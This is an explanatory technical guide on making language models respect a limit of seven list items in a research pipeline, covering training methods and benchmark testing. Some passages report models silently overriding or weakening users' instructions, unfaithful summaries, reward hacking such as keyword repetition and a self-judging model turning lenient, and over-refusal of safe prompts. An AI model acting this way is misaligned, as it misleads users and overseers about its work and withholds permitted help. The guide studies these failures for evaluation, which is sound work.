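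Asking for ten answers per call raised Nemotron's pass rate on the text and code problems by 17 percentage points, to 52%. Asking for 35 raised it by only 6 points, and the smallest model tested, Llama 3.2 1B, did worse with lists of either length. The researchers did not go beyond 35 because models then consistently skipped numbers or cut the list short. Asking for a very long list can therefore produce too few items as well as too many.

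In both studies, the right answer was a known distribution that often called for repeats, while a list of sub-topics should contain none. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Fokkens and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to the pipeline's task, asking Qwen3 models for several different solutions to the same maths problem. It compared independent calls for one solution each, a single call for several solutions, and successive calls that included the earlier solutions in the prompt.

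For Qwen3-8B, 35% of the calculation steps were distinct with separate calls, 64% with a single call, and 80% with one call at a time. The comparison favors the single call because it returned only 2.8 usable solutions on average, versus 4.2 and 4.9 for the other two methods, and a shorter set has less room for repeats. Showing earlier solutions reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94% to 73%, but the other four models lost at most four points.

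Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, tested ways to get varied answers from recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Simply asking for a list of different answers often beat all the previously published methods they tried. They tuned the length of the lists, and argue that a model can list only so many distinct options before the rest become redundant or poor.

A sensible default for the example pipeline is therefore one call for at most seven sub-topics. If the developer instead makes seven calls that share no information, the same formula gives an average of 5.2 distinct sub-topics when ten ideas are equally likely, and 1.6 when one idea has a 91% chance of being chosen in each call.

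To avoid this, each call should include the sub-topics found so far and ask for one that a separate research report would still need to cover. The call should also allow the answer "none". Otherwise, a topic with only four parts will get three filler items. The 57 lists in the planned tree would then take up to 399 calls, and the calls for each list would have to run one after another.

If the calls have to run at the same time, the program can vary the prompt instead. In Jang and colleagues' tests on open-ended survey questions, rewording the question for each call increased the variety of answers as much as having about 2.7 times as many equally likely options would. Changing only spaces and punctuation had almost no effect. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, giving each simulated participant an ordinary persona made the first ideas slightly more varied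 than those of real people. Personas described as creative worked less well.

Showing the model earlier items works best when there are few of them. *Attention Overflow* (2024) gave models an incomplete list and asked them to supply the missing item. All six models repeated listed items much more often once the list had more than 256 items, though newer models may handle longer lists. Seven sub-topics are far below that point, but the example tree has 343 third-level topics, so including the whole tree in every prompt might not prevent repeats between branches.

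## What alignment, safety and instruction-following training change

A developer cannot infer from a model's reputation for safety or alignment that it will obey a limit of seven items. Training changes behaviour only where one reply scores higher than another, so it teaches a model to obey the limit only if a list of twelve would have scored worse than a list of seven.

| Training | What it rewards | Does a list of twelve lose anything? |
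|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Matching the example responses | Only if the examples include limits and keep to them |
| Safety fine-tuning | Refusing harmful requests and answering the rest as usual | No |
| Preference training | Replies that raters prefer | Only if raters notice the extra items and mark them down |
| Reasoning training on maths or code | A correct final answer | No, unless the task also checks the format |
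| Verifiable rewards for output limits | Passing a program's check | Yes, the whole reward |
| Checklist rewards | The share of requirements met | Yes, part of the reward |

### Safety fine-tuning

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, say safety fine-tuning usually aims to make a model refuse unsafe requests and follow safe ones accurately. They experimented on small models trained on artificial data and ran parallel tests on Llama models. The fine-tuning made small changes to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe inputs. A request for sub-topics of coral reef decline is safe, so the changes should barely affect it.

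In an earlier experiment, safety training had little to do with ordinary requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixed 20,000 general instructions with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made a LLaMA model much safer without a significant loss on standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general answer quality and knowledge, not whether the model produced the right number of items.

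Newer studies often use IFEval, a benchmark whose prompts contain rules that a program can check, such as a length or a number of bullet points. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of open models, includes IFEval in a comparison of models trained with and without safety data. It reports that removing the safety data left most other skills about the same.

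*Follow the Gradient* (2026) removed training examples that made models less safe. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the score on one attack test, where lower is safer, fell from 47.7 to 37.0, while the IFEval score rose from 37.2 to 46.1. Removing examples at random raised IFEval to 45.2, so the safety filter explains little of that gain.

Safety training can make a model worse at following instructions if it makes the model refuse too much. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared two ways of building safety into a model's earliest training. One left IFEval scores close to the baseline, but the other, SafeLM, scored substantially lower because it refused many harmless requests.

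None of these experiments separately measured compliance with a cap on list items. Safety fine-tuning appears to leave overshoot roughly unchanged, but this is an inference from what the training rewards. The IFEval results are consistent with it.

Refusals could still damage the example tree. Some fishers use explosives or cyanide, which destroy coral, so "fishing with explosives" is a sensible sub-topic. An over-cautious model may refuse to list its sub-topics. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on too many safety examples refused safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. A program that splits replies at line breaks would treat "I can't help with that" as a list of one item, which is within the cap of seven, so the pipeline would spend $0.50 or more researching the refusal as a sub-topic.

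### Preference training and longer answers

Preference training affects harmless requests directly, because raters compare replies on all kinds of topics. *Tulu 3* describes length bias as common in both human and model preferences. If raters tend to prefer the longer of two replies, training makes long replies more likely.

*ESSA* (2025) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B to score well with a reward model lengthened its average reply by 15% with one algorithm and 19% with another. Because both algorithms lengthened replies, the cause is more likely the reward or data they shared than either algorithm.

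The study did not test lists of a stated length, so it does not show that the trained model would exceed a cap. But 15% more items would turn a list of seven into a list of eight, which alone would add 49% to the research bill in the example pipeline. If the extra length came from longer descriptions of the same seven items, the number of research calls would not change.

Whether training penalizes a wrong count depends on how the raters score replies. For Tulu 3, GPT-4o rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The reply with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random reply with a lower average became the rejected one.

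Suppose two coral lists both score 5 for honesty and truthfulness. The list of seven gets 4 for helpfulness and 5 for instruction-following, an average of 4.75. The list of twelve gets 5 for helpfulness because it covers more. It loses with an average of 4.5 if GPT-4o gives it 3 for instruction-following because it exceeds the cap. But if GPT-4o fails to detect the extra items and gives it 5, the longer list wins with an average of 5, and the training would reward exceeding the cap.

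The second outcome is a realistic risk. In tests by Harada and colleagues, GPT-4o marked many replies as passing when code checks showed that they broke a rule.

Developers have tried to correct the length bias inside the training algorithm. Tulu 3 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. For each reply *y* to a prompt *x*, DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model:

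*D*(*y*) = log [ probability of *y* under the new model ÷ probability of *y* under the starting model ]

Training increases *D*(preferred) − *D*(rejected). But *D* adds up the changes over all the tokens in a reply. If training raises the log probability of every token by 0.01, *D* rises by 1.2 for a 120-token list and by 0.7 for a 70-token list. The length-normalised version divides *D* by the number of tokens, so both lists gain 0.01.

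This version worked best of the DPO variants that the Tulu 3 team tried. However, it changes only how much each pair counts, so if the raters preferred the list of twelve, it is still the preferred reply. A general correction for length also doesn't depend on the limit in the prompt, and a good model should write seven items for one request and thirty for another.

Preference training can improve instruction following when the training pairs target it. In the data for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, about 35% of the 271,409 preference pairs came from sets built to teach precise instruction following. The model's IFEval score rose from 72.8 after instruction tuning to 81.1 after preference training, though the result does not show how much of the rise came from those pairs. Preference training therefore need not make models worse at following limits on item counts.

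### Rewarding a correct count

Training with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. For the coral prompt, the whole check could be a few lines of Python:

```python
import re

def reward(reply):
    items = re.findall(r"^\d+\.", reply, flags=re.MULTILINE)
    return 1 if 1 <= len(items) <= 7 else 0
```

The training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, for example 16.
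2. The function counts the numbered lines in each reply and returns 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for that group.
4. It updates the model so that replies above the average become more probable and replies below it less probable.

If 4 of the 16 lists stay within the cap, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing list scores 0.75 above the average and each failing list scores 0.25 below it. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The method therefore works only on prompts where the model already succeeds some of the time.

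Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied this method to output rules in general and called it IF-RLVR. They took prompts from Tulu 3's instruction-tuning data and attached up to six rules to each, such as a maximum number of sentences or a required keyword. The rules came from the 25 types in IFEval and 29 new types, each with its own checking function. Most runs used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts.

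The table follows the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. IFEval contains types of rule that the training included. IFBench, a newer benchmark, contains 58 types that the training left out. AlpacaEval uses a model to judge general answer quality.

| Training so far | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| + preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
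| + IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| + IF-RLVR with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

After IF-RLVR, the model followed both kinds of rule more often, but it still failed more than half of the unfamiliar ones. Learning to keep to one kind of count also does not reliably teach a model to keep to another. The score rose from 68.6 to 89.3 on IFEval's length rules, but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on IFBench's counting rules, such as including exactly a given number of numerals.

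A cap on list items is closer to the familiar kinds of constraint. IFEval's format rules include an exact number of bullet points, and the model already scored 94.2 on format rules before IF-RLVR and 99.2 afterwards. Those averages also cover several easy rules, so they are only a rough guide to how well the model follows limits on list items.

The range of numbers used in training also matters. In one comparison, models trained on sentence caps between 20 and 40 and tested on caps between 1 and 20 did consistently worse than models whose training covered the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on exactly that range. A model trained only on long lists may therefore be less reliable at a cap of seven.

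Training with up to five or six rules per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three rules and IFBench prompts at most two. Leaving IFEval's length rules out of training hurt results much more than leaving out its format rules, which the model could apparently learn from the other rules.

An alternative is to use the same checking functions to build preference pairs in which the preferred reply passes every rule. Pyatkin and colleagues compared this with verifiable rewards on the same prompts. When they started from the preference-trained model, further DPO training on these pairs gave an IFEval score of 79.7, while verifiable rewards gave 89.7. The IFBench scores were much closer, at 29.3 and 30.6.

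One weakness of the pairs is that they require a fully compliant reply. The five models that supplied replies produced one only 6 to 26% of the time, and they tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Training with verifiable rewards doesn't require a compliant reply in advance, because the model can improve from its own partial successes.

The method can also train models to revise their answers. Pyatkin and colleagues built conversations in which a model first answers freely and then has to rewrite the answer to fit a rule. After training on a mixture of these conversations and single-message prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.9 on IFBench rules in the rewriting task and 54.8 when the rule was in the first message. The first-message score was 34.7 after training on the conversations alone and 45.9 after training on single-message prompts alone.

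### What a counting reward leaves out

The Python function above gives full marks to seven rewordings of "ocean warming". It also accepts seven lines that each combine three topics, and a single line that reads "1. Coral." Training pushes a model towards whatever the function accepts, so a model that found one of these shortcuts could use it without losing marks.

In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt combined a problem about the best price reduction at a flower shop with requirements for at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeated the highlighted keywords over and over and did not attempt the problem.

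Most replies were not that bad, but the average scores show the trade-off. The AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 after IF-RLVR. When GPT-4.1 judged how well replies answered the prompt without its rule, it also preferred the model from before this training. Scores on maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points.

The researchers' remedy was to combine the program's check with a reward model's score. For a prompt with one rule worth 1 point, the combined reward works like this:

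- A reply that keeps the rule and scores above 7 with the reward model gets 2.
- A reply that keeps the rule but scores 7 or less gets 0.5.
- A reply that breaks the rule gets 0, however good it is.

A poor list of seven items therefore still beats an excellent list of eight. After 1,100 training steps, this version recovered most of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept less than half of the gain on IFEval and about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. Neither extreme is ideal for the example pipeline. Code can remove an eighth item after the call, but it can't improve seven poor sub-topics.

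### Checklists with partial credit

Some requirements are easy to state but hard to check with code, such as the rule in the improved coral prompt that one report should not cover two of the sub-topics. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements and a second to judge separately whether the reply meets each one. The reward is the share of requirements met.

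In their example, the reply has to mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and contain exactly three bullet points. A reply that meets two of the three requirements scores 2/3, whereas a strict check would give it 0. Replies that all fail the strict check can therefore still differ in score, so the model can learn from them.

Judging each requirement separately can also reduce noise. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If the judge's errors on *K* requirements are independent, the average of the *K* verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4*K*), or 1/16 for four requirements. One judge's errors about the same reply are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

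However, partial credit weakens a cap. Suppose the checklist for the coral prompt has four requirements: at most seven lines, no repeats, no text outside the list, and coverage of the most important causes. A list of twelve distinct causes that fails only the cap gets 3/4, as does a list of seven that misses an important cause. Training would reward both equally, though the first would disrupt the pipeline far more.

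Dash and colleagues show formally that a checklist improves the training signal for failed replies only if the gain from lower noise outweighs the error from rewarding incomplete work. Adding requirements cannot fix a checklist that gives too much partial credit.

In their experiments, checklist rewards raised IFEval scores by up to 11.1 points, even though the rewards came from a language model rather than code. The quality of the judge was critical. When the model in training served as its own judge with no safeguards, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. It had become a more lenient judge, so its reward rose while its replies got worse. The researchers limited this problem by also training the judge on labelled examples and penalising any general drift towards answering "yes".

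This suggests that a developer who can train a model should use a program to check the count, because the program makes no counting errors and a response that exceeds the cap can lose the full reward. A checklist judge is more useful for checking repeats and coverage.

### Reasoning training

Many recent models have been trained with reinforcement learning on maths and code, where a correct final answer earns the reward. An answer can be correct whether it takes seven lines or twelve, so this training doesn't directly teach a model to obey a limit on the number of items. It could even make the model less likely to obey one if the model drifts away from what it learned in earlier stages.

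The evidence does not show that reasoning itself is the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues also applied IF-RLVR to base models, using a prompt format that encouraged reasoning before the answer. They compared these models with ones that had already received instruction tuning and other training.

| Model family | IFEval, base with reasoning | IFEval, already trained | IFBench, base with reasoning | IFBench, already trained |
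|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

The reasoning models did slightly worse on familiar rules and better on unfamiliar ones. The two groups also differed in their starting point and in how much text they could write, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. A model can learn to reason and to follow output rules in the same training if the reward covers the rules.

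Such training does not by itself provide other abilities. The Qwen2.5 model trained from its base version, almost entirely on output rules, scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on a set of school maths problems.

Reasoning before answering is separate from reasoning training. Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning, and both followed instructions much more often with it. But o3, which always reasons, was among the worst overproducers in the fluency test. A developer therefore can't tell from the label "reasoning model" whether a model will stay within an item limit.

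### When a model overrides the instruction

Models sometimes depart from an instruction in ways that look more like corrections than mistakes, such as drafting a milder payment clause when the user asked for a strict one. They might sometimes produce more items than asked for a similar reason, if training has made them more likely to produce what is supposedly better for the user.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) reports how often this happens in business tasks. The study gave 145 lawful, clear work orders from 12 business areas to 15 models, once each. A model passed if it wrote what the order specified or kept any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft, and failed if it weakened or altered the instruction without flagging the change.

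| Model | Share of orders silently overridden |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

These percentages count unfinished runs as having no override. Leaving those runs out raises the rates to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable. The two Claude models' combined rate was highest in legal work, at 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the other models. The 145 orders were spread over 12 areas, so each area's figure for the Claude models comes from only about two dozen replies.

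AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns. The model acknowledged substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of these conversations, and deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats in 20.0%. These acknowledgements are weak evidence about why the first draft differed, because models often agree with a user who objects.

The rates warrant some caution because AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells language models to businesses and so competes with the developers of the models that did worst. Deciding whether a clause is "weaker" also takes judgement, unlike counting list items. These points do not account for a gap of 36.2% to 5.8%, but a replication by someone without a commercial interest would be stronger evidence.

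These rates do not measure how often the models exceed caps. The largest gaps were in law, human resources, healthcare and finance, where an instruction may seem unfair or risky. A cap on the number of sub-topics of reef decline raises no comparable concern. A developer choosing between models should measure how often each stays within the cap, rather than reject Claude Opus 5.5 because of its record with contracts.

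### Where silent changes come from

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) traced a related behaviour through the stages of training. They asked models to summarise documents, each in two versions that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with what the model had learned. A good summary reports the claim either way, though it may add a separate note of disagreement.

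On sensitive topics such as health misinformation and social bias, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model faithfully summarised 90.9% of the conflicting documents after instruction tuning, but only 36.3% after preference training. The share of summaries that stated the opposite of the document without any signal rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Open hedging hardly changed, so the new failures were mostly ones a reader would not notice.

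The researchers tested whether safety data was responsible by training 8-billion-parameter models with and without it. They measured how much less faithful each model was to conflicting documents than to agreeing ones. On sensitive topics, this gap after preference training was 40.4 percentage points with the safety data and 32.9 without it. About four-fifths of the gap remained without the safety data, even though the model's safety score fell from 80.1 to 48.4. These results support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that safety training is a primary driver.

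The behavior that the preference pairs reward seems to matter more. When the researchers repeated the preference stage with faithful summaries as the preferred replies, the gap across all topics fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not measure whether this made the model less safe.

When the models had no firm belief about a subject and answered directly, all of them were faithful to at least 86.6% of conflicting documents. A list of sub-topics seldom contradicts anything a model has learned, which is another reason to expect silent changes of this type to be rare in the example pipeline. They would be more likely in a branch about a disputed claim, where a model might leave out or reword a sub-topic it had learned was false.

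### The case for judgement, and for saying so

Following an instruction literally is sometimes the wrong goal. If a nurse asks for at most seven interactions of a drug, a model could stay within the limit by listing seven minor ones and omit an eighth that can be fatal. An instruction such as "at most 7 sub-topics" also doesn't specify which sub-topics to include or how broad each should be.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to give judgement a larger role. The company's post *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement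 in situations their instructions don't cover.

On this view, a model should normally follow an explicit cap, because the instruction covers the case. It should use judgement to choose the seven items. In the drug example, it would list the fatal interaction first and leave out a minor one to stay within the cap.

Publishing a standard also does not guarantee that models will follow it. *BMMS* (2026) tested models on rules that the Model Spec marks as hard constraints. GPT-4o violated 41.5% of them and a newer OpenAI model violated 31.7%, while two Claude models, which OpenAI did not train, violated 22.0% and 23.2%.

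However much judgement a model should use, flagging a departure from instructions lets the user accept or reverse it, as in "I have listed eight because the last one can be fatal." If a model alters a contract without comment, the user may sign it without noticing the change.

Models do not reliably flag conflicting instructions. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on pairs of conflicting persona instructions. The models often recognised the conflict when asked directly, but they rarely mentioned it while doing the task. Models could also fail to mention the conflict in a prompt that combines "be comprehensive" with "at most 7".

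Prompts can also suppress the flags by accident. Zahraei and colleagues tried an instruction to summarise faithfully and add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. It helped most models, but Gemma 3 12B's overall faithfulness fell by 6.6 points. On social topics, that model had often reported the claim correctly and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction banned disclaimers, and the model's rate of faithful summaries on those topics fell by 26.3 points.

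The improved coral prompt has the same weakness, because it allows nothing before or after the list. Removing that rule would let stray sentences into the list of topics. It is better to request JSON with two fields, one for the sub-topics and one for an optional note. The model can then stay within the limit and use the note to report that it left out an eighth cause. The program passes on only the first field and saves the note for the developer. It can still detect an eighth item by counting the items in the first field, whether or not the note mentions it.

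## Measuring how often a model keeps the limit

The best-known public benchmarks for instruction following don't report how often a model stays within a limit on the number of list items. Developers can use them to shortlist models, but have to run their own test to find out how often a model breaks a limit such as "at most 7 sub-topics".

### What public benchmarks cover

IFEval made it common to check output rules with code. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) limited the benchmark to instructions that a short program can verify, such as "write 450 to 500 words". They added one to three of these instructions to each base prompt, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and edited the results by hand. The benchmark has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction.

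Only one of IFEval's 25 instruction types concerns the number of list items, and it sets an exact count of bullet points. It has "at most" limits on words and sentences, but none on list items. Purpura and colleagues give an average of 1.54 instructions per prompt, so if every type were equally common, the bullet-point rule would appear in about 33 prompts.

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts. By 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues considered IFEval saturated, because many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Their own benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 unfamiliar types of rule. Most of its prompts add a rule to a question that a real user once sent to a chatbot. One odd combination, shown on Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page, is a multiple-choice question about night-time air pollution that also requires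 at least ten palindromes.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench when it came out. On 23 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. That gap is about one prompt out of 300. The margin of error for a test of that size is roughly four percentage points, so these scores don't show which of the three models is best.

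Even a large gap in IFBench scores would be weak evidence about how well models obey limits on list length, because none of the 58 constraint types caps the number of list items. Four types fix the number of rows in a data table or the number of quiz questions, and two set a minimum number of bullets or sub-bullets. A model could fail one prompt in six because it cannot alternate words with odd and even numbers of syllables, and still stay within every cap in the example pipeline.

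*LIFEBench*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, tests caps on length rather than on the number of items. It combines 360 tasks with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters in Chinese), and three kinds of limit ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). A third of the resulting 10,800 cases are caps. On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60 out of 100. On caps, 19 scored above 90. GPT-4o scored 49.1 on exact lengths and 97.0 on caps. Caps are easier partly because a model can keep many of them by accident. For example, a model that would have written 300 words anyway will satisfy every cap from 512 words upwards.

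MOSAIC, Purpura and colleagues' benchmark, more closely resembles a company's long prompt. It combines four kinds of business text with eight products and adds between 1 and 20 constraints from a set of 21. One constraint calls for lists with dashes but doesn't specify how many items. The order of the constraints varies across the 4,000 prompts, so the results can show whether a rule's position affects how often models follow it. A developer with a long prompt could likewise test the cap in several places.

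| Benchmark | Size | Limits on quantity | Share about the number of list items |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 prompts | Words, sentences, paragraphs, bullet points and others | 1 of 25 types, an exact count |
| IFBench | 300 prompts | Words, keywords, table rows and others | 6 of 58 types: 4 exact counts of rows or questions, 2 minimums for bullets or sub-bullets |
| LIFEBench | 10,800 cases | Words or characters | None |
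| MOSAIC | 4,000 prompts | Sentences, paragraphs, words per sentence | None of 21 types |

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has a prompt set closer to the pipeline's task. It includes 97 brainstorming prompts for lists of 3 to 5 items and 96 for lists of 15 to 20. Because these are ranges, a list can also fail for having too few items, which a cap would allow.

### Scores that are not violation rates

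IFEval and IFBench both have a strict and a loose score. The loose score is meant to allow harmless additions such as "Sure, here it is:". To compute it, the checking program also tries versions of the reply without its first line, its last line or both, and passes the reply if any version follows the rule. A reply consisting of nine bullets can therefore pass the rule "exactly 7 bullet points", because removing the first and last lines leaves seven. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can pass replies that break a rule, and recommend it only as a complement to the strict score. Some published results use the loose score alone, including the IFBench scores from the model developer Liquid AI.

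LIFEBench gives partial credit. For an exact target, let *D* be the reply's length minus the target, divided by the target. The score is 100 × e^(5*D*) for a reply that is too short and 100 × e^(−2*D*) for one that is too long. Zhang and colleagues penalise excess length less because a user can delete extra text.

For a target of seven items, this formula gives lists of twelve and five items the same score, 24. In the example pipeline, though, twelve items per call cost $864 and five cost $62.50. Caps are scored with a similar formula, so GPT-4o's score of 97.0 on caps does not mean that it exceeded 3% of them.

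MOSAIC's score for a whole prompt is the share of constraints that the reply meets. A reply that breaks one of ten constraints gets 0.9, whereas IFEval's prompt-level score would be 0.

### A test with the pipeline's own prompts

A small home-made test can mislead. In *When Models Can't Follow*, Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025) gave 256 models the same 20 prompts, once each, and checked the answers with code. The overall pass rate was 43.7%, but the rates for individual tasks ranged from 2.7% on a text-manipulation task to 80.1% on another, so the average depended heavily on the choice of tasks. They also set a ten-second time limit, which may have lowered the scores of slow reasoning models, and a temperature of 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token almost every time. A pipeline that samples at a higher temperature can get an item over the limit that such a test would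 never reveal.

A test for the example pipeline could work like this:

1. Use the pipeline's exact prompt, model version, sampling settings and output maximum.
2. Collect 40 topics. Take most of them from real runs, at every level of the tree, and add some with a known, small number of parts, such as "the moons of Mars".
3. Run each topic with caps of 3, 5, 7 and 12, and also with no cap.
4. Repeat each combination five times, in a new conversation each time.
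5. Save every reply with its stop reason, and count the items with code.

This takes 40 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 calls. They only produce lists, so the test avoids the $0.50 research calls.

The runs without a cap show how many items the model produces by default. If it usually produces six, always staying within a cap of 7 doesn't show that it obeys caps, but the cap of 3 would test that. Using several caps also shows whether the model's lists stay the same length whatever the prompt specifies.

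A test needs narrow topics to detect padding, which means adding items that don't belong just to fill the list. Mars has two moons, for example, so a list of seven moons is wrong even if the cap allows seven. Almost any model would keep the cap on narrow topics, so the test also needs broad ones, such as coral reef decline, where models are most likely to exceed it.

The test should count items with the same code that splits replies in the pipeline, because the next stage receives whatever that code produces. Before the test, the developer should try the code on a few hand-written replies with known item counts, including a list with sub-bullets, an empty list and a refusal.

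### What to report

Four figures describe most of what can go wrong with a cap of seven:

| Figure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Violation rate | Calls with more than 7 items ÷ all calls |
| Mean overshoot | Total number of items beyond the seventh ÷ all calls |
| Distinct count | Average number of items per list after merging near-duplicates |
| Share cut off | Calls that hit the output maximum ÷ all calls |

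The developer should calculate how often the model keeps the limit separately for each cap and for broad and narrow topics. The developer should also list refusals and replies that do not parse separately, but still count them in the total, because leaving them out would make an unreliable model look better.

The violation rate and the mean overshoot can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model A returns eight items in 5% of calls, model B returns thirty in 1% of calls, and all their other lists have exactly seven. If the calls are independent, the example pipeline would perform as follows:

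| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 5% | 1% |
| Mean overshoot | 0.05 items | 0.23 items |
| Runs in which all 57 planned calls keep the cap | 5% | 56% |
| Average research cost per run | $175 | $189 |
| Research cost if only the first call breaks the cap | $196 | $735 |

Model B is better when the next stage fails on any list longer than seven items, while Model A is better for a developer who mainly wants to avoid large bills. Reporting the longest list in the test also helps, since a rare list of thirty items may barely change the average.

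Counting distinct items requires a stated rule for when to merge two items, and a person should check a sample of the merged and unmerged pairs. The share of lists that are cut off matters even when the violation rate is zero, because a list that stops partway through its fifth item still counts as within the limit.

### Why a model should not do the counting

A second model asked to check which replies broke the limit can compare a count with the limit incorrectly, a mistake that a program evaluating `count > 10` cannot make. In one reported case, a user had Claude Opus 4 check whether a coach's chat messages stayed within a maximum of 10 sentences. It repeatedly classed messages of 2 to 7 sentences as violations, even though the counts in its own report were all below ten. The mistake was therefore in comparing the counts with the limit.

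Newer models may handle this case correctly, but judges still make many errors on output rules in general. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' verdicts with those of human annotators on replies to 842 instructions. It used an F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a judge flags every broken constraint and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.681, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.610 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.297. People who had not helped to create the labels scored 0.744.

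Judges did better on numerical and format rules than on style, so these averages probably understate how well they judge counts. Taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised the correlation between GLM-4.6's rankings and the human ones only from 0.422 to 0.484, and more votes brought no further gain.

Even an accurate judge can greatly inflate the measured violation rate when violations are rare. If a model breaks the cap in 0.1% of calls, 10,000 replies contain about 10 violations. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the compliant replies adds about 100 false ones, so the measured rate is around 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

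A judge model is still useful for finding the near-duplicates behind the distinct count.

### How many calls it takes

If the true violation rate is *p* and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

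After 300 calls without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 1%. At that rate, 44% of the example pipeline's runs would still contain at least one violation. IFEval has about 33 bullet-point prompts, so even a perfect score on them would leave an upper bound of about 9%.

For 95% of its runs to have no violations, the example pipeline needs a violation rate below about 0.09% per list call. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3,300 calls (3/0.0009) without a violation. The pipeline makes that many list calls in 58 full runs.

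One violation does not prove that the model is too unreliable, but it makes the test longer:

| Violations found | 95% upper bound | Calls needed to show a rate below 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,300 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 5,300 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 7,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 8,600 |

The developer has to choose the number of calls in advance, because adding calls after each violation until the result looks good would make the bound too optimistic.

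A model that stays within the permitted violation rate can also fail this test. If its true violation rate is 0.045%, half the permitted maximum, it has a 23% chance of completing 3,300 calls without a violation.

These numbers are correct only if the calls are independent, but Vasileva found that models tend to fail the same prompt in the same way. A common approximation for the equivalent number of independent calls is to divide the number of calls by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of calls per topic and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 330 topics, ten calls each and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,300 calls give about as much information as 890 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.09% to 0.34%.

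The 1,000-call test above is therefore good for comparing models and finding problem topics, but not for showing that violations are rare. It has only 200 calls at a cap of seven, spread over 40 topics. A test meant to show that violations are rare should use one cap and as many different topics as possible, ideally with one call each.

A longer pipeline requires more test calls. A fourth level would raise the planned list calls from 57 to 400, and the developer would need more than 23,000 test calls without a violation. Even then, the result would apply only to topics like those in the test. In a long pipeline, testing can't replace code that enforces the cap on every call, but it can show how often the model will exceed the cap and whether the lists are any good after the code enforces it.

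### When to repeat the test

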